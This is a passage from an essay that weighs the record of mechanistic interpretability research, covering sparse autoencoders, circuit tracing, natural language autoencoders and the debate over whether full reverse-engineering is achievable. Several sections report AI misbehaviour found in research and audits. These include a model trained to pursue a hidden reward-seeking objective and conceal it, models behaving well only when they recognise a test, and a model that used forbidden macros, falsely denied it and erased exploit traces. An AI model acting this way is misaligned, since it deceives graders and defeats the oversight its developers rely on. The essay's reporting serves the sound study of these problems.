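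British AI lost much of its funding, and research continued mainly at a few universities. Edinburgh, the leading centre, had to end its work on Freddy, a robot that could assemble a wooden toy from a heap of parts. It is hard to say how much of this the report caused, because the Edinburgh researchers were also quarrelling among themselves. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, the government's response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

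Lighthill was largely right about the programs of his day. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field, objected that AI researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion. That was true, but they still had no general way round it.

Lighthill's longer-term judgements look much worse. In a televised debate in 1973, he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. Robots that can do any household job are still not common, but a single AI model can now translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. These models are neural networks, an approach that revived after 1986. It began with attempts to model the brain, and engineers turned it into practical tools. Lighthill had written off this kind of link between brain research and engineering.

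The later successes don't show that the Council should have kept paying for everything. They needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1973, and another decade of work on robots like Freddy might not have brought them much closer. Lighthill's clearest mistake was to treat the failure of the existing methods as a reason to give up the aim. A smaller cut would have saved nearly as much money and left more people ready to use better methods when they arrived.

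As an outsider, Lighthill had no earlier decision about AI to defend. Research on escalation suggests that such a person is less likely to continue a failing project, but independence does not help anyone predict which methods will eventually work. Funders also risk more blame for continuing a programme that fails than for closing one that would have succeeded, because everyone can see the waste but usually nobody finds out about the missed success. A funder who did not start a programme therefore has a reason to close it too early, just as the person who started it has a reason to keep it open too long.

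### The label "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the social history of interpretability research, including the several ways people use the word "mechanistic". In its narrow technical sense, the word describes research that identifies the causes of a network's behaviour inside the network. In a broader sense, it covers almost any study of a network's internals. It also has a cultural sense, referring to the work of a particular community that grew up around Chris Olah's essays, companies such as Anthropic, and online forums about the dangers of AI.

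Another group, from natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), had been studying the internals of language models for years. It had its own workshops and often used similar methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community attracted attention and money, partly from people and organisations concerned about AI safety. Its label became valuable, and some researchers from the older group began to use it for their own work.

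When a label has several meanings, it is hard to keep the kind of public record that Lakatos wanted. Supporters of mechanistic interpretability can count any useful study of a network's internals as a success, while critics can blame the programme for methods that its founders never used. The choice of meaning also affects how old the programme seems. It looks young to someone who counts from *Zoom In*, published in 2020, but it has had much more time to deliver if older work on the same questions is included.

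Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has technical objections to mechanistic interpretability, but he also thinks it owes some of its support to people's deference to leading figures. Deference can be sensible for new students, who have little else to go on. But if fifty students join a field because they all trust the same person, their choices reflect only one opinion, so the size of the field is poor evidence that its methods are promising, much like the three mathematicians' agreement about the Moon in 1747.

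All of this is testimony from people who are involved. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older research community, and Hendrycks favours other approaches to AI safety. They know the field well but have not measured how much money the label attracts or how many people defer to its leaders. A funder could test the label's effect by sending reviewers the same proposal with and without the word "mechanistic". To test for deference, someone could check whether researchers tend to change direction soon after a leading figure does, before any new results appear. Azoulay and colleagues could measure a similar effect because they had thousands of subfields to compare, but a study of interpretability would have only a handful of leading figures to follow.

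## What has mechanistic interpretability promised, and what has it delivered?

Lakatos wanted the record of every research programme to be public. The record for mechanistic interpretability has to separate hopes from dated forecasts, because only a dated forecast can be late. Since 2020, researchers in the field have published many hopes but very few dated forecasts.

### Hopes and deadlines

For *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah's team studied networks that classify images. The team thought that mathematics could settle claims about a small enough circuit and that, with effort, "statements about model behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits". It also imagined that, if different networks really do form the same features, there could be a "periodic table of visual features" for all networks, but it gave no date for either hope.

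In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained how mechanistic interpretability might make AI safer. Developers would like to know that a model will never lie. Ordinary tests cannot establish this, because they measure average behaviour in situations somebody has thought of. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to check the features instead of the situations. Olah wrote, without giving a date, that "there might be a path if we can solve both superposition and scalability", and that the plan had "a significant chance of not working".

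*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's first large paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), was bolder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal text, and people could label most of those they examined. Anthropic announced that the next main obstacle to understanding large models was "engineering rather than science". This implied that researchers mainly needed to apply the method on a larger scale, though it was still not a forecast.

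In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. However, about 65 percent of the 34 million features never became active in a large sample of text. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They estimated that finding every feature this way would take far more computing power than training the model had.

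In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he would "bet strongly in favor of interpretability reaching this point within 5-10 years", where "this point" meant "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI". That puts the deadline between April 2030 and April 2035.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the latest fair deadline is 31 December 2027. He didn't say how to count model problems, or how often a method must succeed to be reliable. A company may set a goal that it expects to miss, so missing this one would be weaker evidence against the programme than losing the ten-year bet.

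### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) took up much of the field's effort from late 2023 to early 2025. For most of that time, researchers judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt a model's internal activity from a few features, and by how easily people could label those features. Then several groups tested whether SAEs helped with other tasks.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The usual simple method is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight, adds the results and flags the request if the total is high. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

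There was good reason to expect SAEs to do better. As Olah had pointed out, a probe can find a "dog head detector" in a layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head well. Such a probe may fail when the usual combination changes. If SAE features are the units the network really uses, a probe built from a few of them should work better on unfamiliar examples.

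The Google DeepMind team found the opposite. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from the training examples. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training new SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

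*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs. One task was to detect a concept in a text, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. A simple method takes the model's average activity on texts with the concept, subtracts its average on texts without it, and looks for that difference. This method scored about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for SAE features.

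The other task was steering, which means adding something to a model's internal activity to change what it writes. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAE features scored about 0.17 and the difference of averages about 0.24. Asking the model to write about the concept scored about 0.89.

Part of the SAEs' poor result came from how the researchers chose features. A feature can respond to a concept in the input without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead selected features by their effect on the output, and steering with SAEs improved two- to threefold. That made SAEs competitive with some trained methods, but not with asking the model in a prompt to write about the concept.

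A method that is worse on average can still be useful if it does better in some cases. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation examples, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE probes included. They repeated this with very few examples, unbalanced examples, wrong labels and examples from a new source, where SAEs seemed most likely to help. SAE probes did best on some tasks, but adding them to the choices brought no consistent improvement.

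In these tests, the method failed to beat a baseline, like the scanner that does no better than a blood test. Other tests check more directly whether SAE features are the parts of a network's computation.

One of them repeats a check from an earlier kind of interpretability. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the networks' trained weights with random numbers. Some popular methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

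Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, did something similar with language models of up to about 7 billion weights. By an automatic measure, features from SAEs trained on random networks were about as easy to label as features from trained networks. A random network still passes on much of the structure of its input, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "court" in a network that has learned nothing about courts. A sensible label is therefore very weak evidence that a network uses the feature, though this result doesn't make the features of trained networks meaningless.

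Different SAEs also find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. The SAEs had 131,000 features each and shared only about 30 percent of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones miss. They also trained a second SAE on the features of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".

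This is a problem for Olah's hope of checking a complete list. If two researchers get different lists from the same model, neither can be sure that theirs includes every dangerous feature. But another method might still produce a stable list, or several different lists might each be useful.

### Finding a hidden objective

In the probing tests, researchers had labelled examples of what they were looking for. SAEs need no labels, so they may be more useful for finding something nobody has thought of.

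Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They secretly trained a version of Claude to seek high ratings from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training. They first gave it documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason.

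Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, some of them with the help of SAEs. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed.

The design is better than most in the field, because the judges knew the right answer and the teams did not. But it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data. A later experiment strengthens this doubt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), an automated auditor succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that did not. The SAE may have worked mainly as a search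 engine for the suspicious documents, which would be of little help unless the auditors have those documents.

### Tracing circuits

In March 2025 Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing, which follows the influence of one feature on another through a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced some parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with components similar to SAEs, then traced which features had led to a given word.

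When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because changing it produced the expected answer. The researchers also found that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that would end with it. Many people had assumed that a model that produces one word at a time does not plan ahead.

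Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases they saw only part of the computation, and analysing a short prompt could take hours. The model with replaced parts chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. Circuit tracing has therefore partly fulfilled the hope of 2020, but only for selected prompts, not for the model's behaviour in general.

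In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the tangle by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a given task. One task was to close a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had about a dozen parts, and the researchers could say what each did. The model could still do the task when they disabled everything else, but not when they disabled the circuit.

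Across the tasks tested, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. This is the closest anyone has come to fully explaining a language-model behaviour. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so nobody will build a leading commercial model this way. Explaining a sparse model also does not explain the ordinary models that people use.

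### A model that recognised its tests

The best-known practical success used a much simpler method. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users. The measured rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0 percent, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

Anthropic's researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to being in a test, and subtracted it while the model worked. The model then misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better at this than the simple direction.

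The 8 percent is not the true rate in ordinary use, because subtracting the direction removed only part of the model's awareness of being in a test, and altering a model's internal activity can also make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. Researchers can partly check for such side effects by subtracting random directions of the same strength. But the original 0 percent was clearly unsafe to rely on, and rerunning the same tests would not have revealed that. Interpretability helped here although nobody had anything close to a complete explanation of the model.

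### Turning internal activity into sentences

By 2026 Anthropic was using a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It works on the same principle as an SAE but uses English text in place of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives the internal activity at a single point in a text and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

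1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activity)

The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

A paragraph can score well without being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. The resulting explanations still contain many false statements. For example, an NLA reading a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. The researchers therefore trust a theme that recurs at several points in a text more than any single claim.

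Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the model with the invented Oxford study, using an AI system as the auditor. It reports that auditors with NLAs found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data. Auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help.

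This is a real improvement on a hard task. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten auditors would succeed about 75 percent of the time with NLAs, compared with at most 26 percent without them. But in a real audit, someone would have to pick out the one correct report from about nine wrong ones without knowing the answer.

The test was also easier than a real audit, because an auditor who did not already know the answer would not know which layer to choose. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases, but never the idea that connected them.

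NLAs also provided a new way to measure how often models suspect they are being tested without saying so. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while programming, the NLA explanations referred to being tested in 16 percent of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent on a common programming benchmark and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations.

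The comparison between tests and ordinary use is more trustworthy than the percentages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a case if any one of 50 explanations mentioned a test. If each explanation had just a 0.3 percent chance of wrongly mentioning one, about 14 percent of cases would be counted by mistake. They therefore treat the measure as relative. As evidence for the measure, they found that the count rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and usually fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

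### How far can anyone trust the explanations?

Later papers in 2026 tested what NLA explanations are good for. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes the ability to match an explanation to its conversation from the ability to spot false claims in it. For each of 40 conversations, a monitoring model compared the true explanation with eight explanations of other conversations, and it picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When it compared the true explanation with fluent versions in which one, two or four claims were false, it picked the true one only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

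An explanation can be detailed enough to identify a conversation even if nobody can tell which of its claims are right, much as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same complaint on more philosophical grounds, and takes the aim of interpretability to be a verifiable account of an internal state.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether interpretability tools help to predict behaviour. They collected odd things that models do in ordinary use and then changed the prompts to find the cause. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model misread a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

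An AI system then had to predict, from the original conversation, whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. In some trials it could also use SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two models under study and three families of AI predictor, and a night of automated attempts to find better ways of using the tools did not change it.

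The explanations usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The NLA's explanations did so for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better in auditing games because a planted motive shows up as something foreign to the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and the predictor can read it without any tool.

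Three of the four people who wrote this paper had also worked on NLAs, so the test is not independent, but the result is more convincing because they had little reason to want it. The test has two main limits. The predictor could read the model's internal activity but not change it, so the result does not count against steering or circuit tracing. Also, researchers could find all the causes by editing a prompt, whereas people most want interpretability for causes they cannot find that way.

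Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report more encouraging results from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it texts and asked about the writer's age or native language, or when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it saw NLA explanations of its own activity than when it saw the text. The NLAs brought out information that the model had but did not use when answering. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could usually answer such questions better from the text alone, which made it a stronger baseline for these tasks.

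Bazzani and Mossing also found that every test score improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. SAE researchers had run into the same difficulty. Accurate reconstruction is easy to measure and reward, but beyond a certain point, better reconstruction no longer means a more useful explanation.

### A workspace inside the model

Some neuroscientists believe that the brain has a "global workspace", a small store of information that many processes can use and that people can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed something with similar functions.

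Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words a given pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer they calculate how a small change in activity h would change the activity in the final layer, and average the answer over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers J. They then score every word in the model's vocabulary by

softmax(W · norm(Jh))

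where W is the model's own table for turning final activity into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Because of the averaging, the words at the top of the list are ones that the activity tends to lead to in general, and not just in one conversation.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed what the lens had found, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning.

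The most interesting result came from testing a prediction. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak, then training what it says when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever they interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new ethical content from the workspace.

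This comes close to what Lakatos meant by a novel prediction. The prediction would be more impressive if no rival account led to it, but a sceptic could say that training a model on ethical statements might improve its behaviour for many reasons. The effect of removing the new content is harder to explain that way.

The lens is also incomplete. It works only for concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and it misses most of the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have reverse-engineered a model.

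Outsiders have begun to examine the work. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. Their commentary is useful, but it does not replicate the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a much weaker check than repeating the experiments on reasoning and training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. NLAs have somewhat better outside support, since the researcher Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar method.

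### Interpretability in audits before release

Anthropic now uses these tools when testing new models, and publishes some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

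The NLA picked up something more worrying in Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work. In another case the model removed the traces of a security exploit, which the explanations described as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing mention that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that nobody had told it about.

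The Russian answers are the best-supported example, because the researchers could find the faulty data. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model intended to deceive a grader. Karvonen and colleagues add that in four published NLA case studies, including the Russian answers, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. People who already knew the answers wrote those descriptions, so they may have included hints. It is still reasonable to demand this comparison, because asking a model to guess takes far less compute than training an NLA.

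Nearly all of these examples come from Anthropic, which developed the tools and chose which cases to publish. They show that interpretability can find real problems in commercial models, but not how many problems it missed, which is needed to judge the 2027 goal. The auditing game does provide a success rate, but it was 12 to 15 percent with a favourably chosen layer, far short of detecting most problems reliably.

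| Promise | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain model behaviour in terms of circuits | 2020 | No date | Clear circuits in small sparse models, partial ones for about a quarter of prompts tried on a commercial model | Partly delivered |
| A "periodic table" of features that all networks share | 2020, as a possibility | No date | SAEs trained on the same model can disagree about its features | Open |
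| A complete list of features, to support claims such as "this model will never lie" | May 2023 | No date | No complete list | Not delivered |
| Understanding large models is now mainly a matter of engineering | October 2023 | No date | SAEs work on large models but lost to simpler methods on several tasks | Larger scale delivered, understanding not |
| "Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | 2027 | Some real problems found in audits, 12 to 15 percent success in an auditing game | Not yet met, with up to a year left |
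| A reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI | April 2025 | April 2030 to April 2035 | Useful tools whose explanations are often wrong | Not yet due |

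## Do interpretability researchers think the ambitious aim has failed?

Researchers who agree about most of this record still disagree about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Some doubt it can be done. Others think it may be possible but is too far off to deserve much of the field's effort, and others think recent progress justifies carrying on. Even the harshest critics do not want all of this work to stop.

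### Are neural networks too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the most general argument against the aim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They describe a complex system as having huge numbers of parts with countless weak connections between them. Scientists rarely explain such a system by starting from its smallest parts. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Large neural networks are complex systems too, they argue, so researchers should expect to learn more from patterns across many neurons than from single neurons and circuits.

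The weather example is weaker than it looks. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they calculate how air moves through the atmosphere, using equations that physicists can derive from the behaviour of molecules. This is still a mechanistic explanation, only with larger parts. The example supports looking for parts of the right size, which SAE researchers were trying to do when they turned from neurons to features. Unlike the atmosphere, a network is also trained to perform a task, which may give it parts with recognisable jobs.

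In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) answers a similar objection by pointing out that biologists study much messier systems and don't seem discouraged. He thinks networks should be easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. His argument is only partly reassuring, since nobody designed the mechanisms inside a network. But researchers can rerun a network as often as they like and change any number in it, while biologists have no such control over an animal.

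Daniel Tan's *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) describes a thought experiment from neuroscience in which a scientist studies a microprocessor by disabling one piece at a time. Engineers understand the chip at every level, but the scientist would fail to discover how it is organised. Interpretability researchers use much the same technique on neural networks, so the thought experiment casts doubt on the technique. It also weakens the case against the ambitious aim, because the chip does have a readable structure. A method's failure on a neural network is therefore only weak evidence that the network has none.

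Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the size of advanced models, whose weights fill terabytes. A person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to compress the model about a billion times. If so short an explanation existed, they suggest, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. A short summary would also leave out rare cases, and the danger is often in those cases.

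But an explanation can be much shorter than the thing it explains. One sentence about alphabetical order explains how to use a telephone directory, although it could not replace the directory. An explanation also doesn't have to fit in one person's memory, because engineers can look up the part they need, as programmers do with long programs. The point about rare cases is much stronger, because a summary that is right 99.9 percent of the time may still miss the one situation in which a model does something terrible. A model's size is therefore a good reason to doubt that interpretability will prove the model safe, though not to doubt that it will find particular faults.

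The rest of their case is historical. Besides saliency maps and SAEs, they describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence but responded to other kinds when researchers tried a different collection of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the team slightly changed the format of the task, those neurons explained less of the model's performance.

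Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in May 2025, because the first auditing game and the work on circuit tracing had already appeared. But they were right to expect good results from simpler methods. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Anthropic used a pattern of this kind when it subtracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of tests. Their advice is milder than their title suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce the resources for mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it will not work, but let some people continue.

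### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to turn out well, and it wants its own research to be useful within about ten years. Because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, it especially values quick results. It also believes that researchers make faster progress when they can check their ideas against a measurable task, and that the field's useful results so far needed only partial understanding.

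The remaining premise is that near-complete reverse-engineering is "far out of reach". SAEs leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and the team sees no sign of this error going away. The error is not just noise, because larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones missed. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others may also compensate, obscuring what it did. And newer models reason at length and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain than when a model only predicted the next word.

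The team suspects that a network contains some readable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made progress only on the readable part. If so, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right to worry about rare cases.

The team concludes that one more interpretability researcher will probably do more good by working on a safety-related proxy task. It does not claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and it cannot rule out that such work would succeed with enough time and money. The team says it is giving up "in a strictly technical sense", because it no longer pursues complete reverse-engineering itself.

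Other people's summaries can make Nanda's position sound more final than his own words do. Rob Wiblin, introducing his interview with Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda himself said that the idea of full understanding "hasn't really panned out", as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give robust guarantees about it. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* takes a similar view. It expects no method to detect deception reliably, but recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

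The team's argument is weakest where it moves from "far out of reach" to advice for the next researcher. That advice depends on how many people already work on reverse-engineering, and the team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether the ambitious version is overcrowded. It believes most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven science, but much of that science is not reverse-engineering. Someone could agree with the team about the difficulty and still think too few people are trying.

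*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticises the new plan from the opposite side. It argues that researchers who keep interpretability tools but judge them by safety scores may end up with the disadvantages of both approaches, because they do the extra work of looking inside the model and must still beat methods that skip it. They may then drop any work that teaches them something without raising a score. Its example is the NLA, whose explanations can be false.

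This warning is reasonable, but the example only partly supports it. NLAs helped auditors find a hidden motive, and that task tests understanding as well as providing a safety score.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, answered Nanda's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares studying a model's behaviour to looking for a fault in a program by making it print messages, which each give a little information and can add up to a misleading picture. Studying the model's internals is like using a debugger, which lets the programmer look inside the program and quickly spot wrong assumptions. Researchers most need such a tool when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be behaving well only until it has a chance to misbehave.

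Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's models. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of system.

Gao cites simpler explanations as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

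This comparison favours the new work, as Gao partly concedes. His team trained new models to be readable, while the researchers in 2022 had to work with an existing model. He guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to a small part of an ordinary one. Even in the sparse models, a random neuron is much harder to read than one in a chosen circuit.

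His next target is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2. Even GPT-2 is very far from a current commercial model. Researchers also face obstacles other than size, since the networks in AlgZoo, a collection published in January 2026, are uninterpreted despite having fewer than 1,500 weights.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, an early response to a funder's call for proposals, proposes a sensible test for this kind of work. If researchers have explained many small circuits and the work is neither getting easier nor teaching them anything general, they should concentrate on larger models instead. Gao has good evidence that the work is getting easier, but much less so far that it is teaching researchers anything general.

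Nanda's team values measurable progress, and Gao replies that ambitious work can be measured too. Researchers can switch off everything outside a circuit, or replace a network's activity with what their explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests. Gao sees this as room for improvement. But when every method scores zero, researchers cannot tell which is closest to success, so they have to use weaker tests in the meantime.

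One commenter asked Gao what "fully understand" means, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If it means being able to answer any particular question about the model, the commenter argued, a person must still show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue, so the objection was mainly to the goal as Gao had stated it.

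Another commenter argued that methods which search for warning signs are limited, because a model trained to stop showing a warning sign may learn to hide the problem. Someone who understands the cause can correct it directly. This commenter thinks a project should count as "promising" if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

Ten years is a reasonable time to allow for a difficult science, and Amodei's longer forecast also ran to ten years. But almost any project *could* lead somewhere in that time. The definition would be more useful if it included a probability and a result to expect before the ten years are over.

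### Can researchers plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to how Nanda's team chooses its projects. He thinks it is nearly impossible to say beforehand what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Requiring researchers to show a route to impact within ten years will therefore steer them away from such discoveries. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress is incremental, so people who think incremental work can succeed should generally prefer it.

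Both men may be right, because most progress can be incremental while a few discoveries matter more than all the rest. But Ngo chose his examples from people who succeeded, and Newton's case supports him less than it seems to. Newton did not need to know how people would use his theory, but he could check it against the Moon, the comets and the shape of the Earth. His example is a reason to let researchers work without knowing how their results will be used, as long as they can test them. Nanda's team takes a similar view. It thinks people who want only scientific understanding need no route to impact but should still check their insights on objective tasks.

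Ngo and Shah's disagreement narrowed as they continued. Ngo distinguished science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering, which tries to make models safer without such insight, and from work that mainly helps to persuade politicians and company leaders. He counts ambitious interpretability as science, and fears that the pragmatic kind will drift from engineering towards persuasion. He also denied thinking that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence deeply. Shah pointed out that most people would call much of Ngo's "engineering" science. Shah still thinks such work makes the world substantially safer on the whole, while Ngo is unsure whether much of it does good or harm.

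Ngo complains that most of the AI safety field has given up on fundamental questions, whereas Nanda's team thinks curiosity-driven science gets too much attention within interpretability. These claims can both be true, because interpretability is only one part of AI safety.

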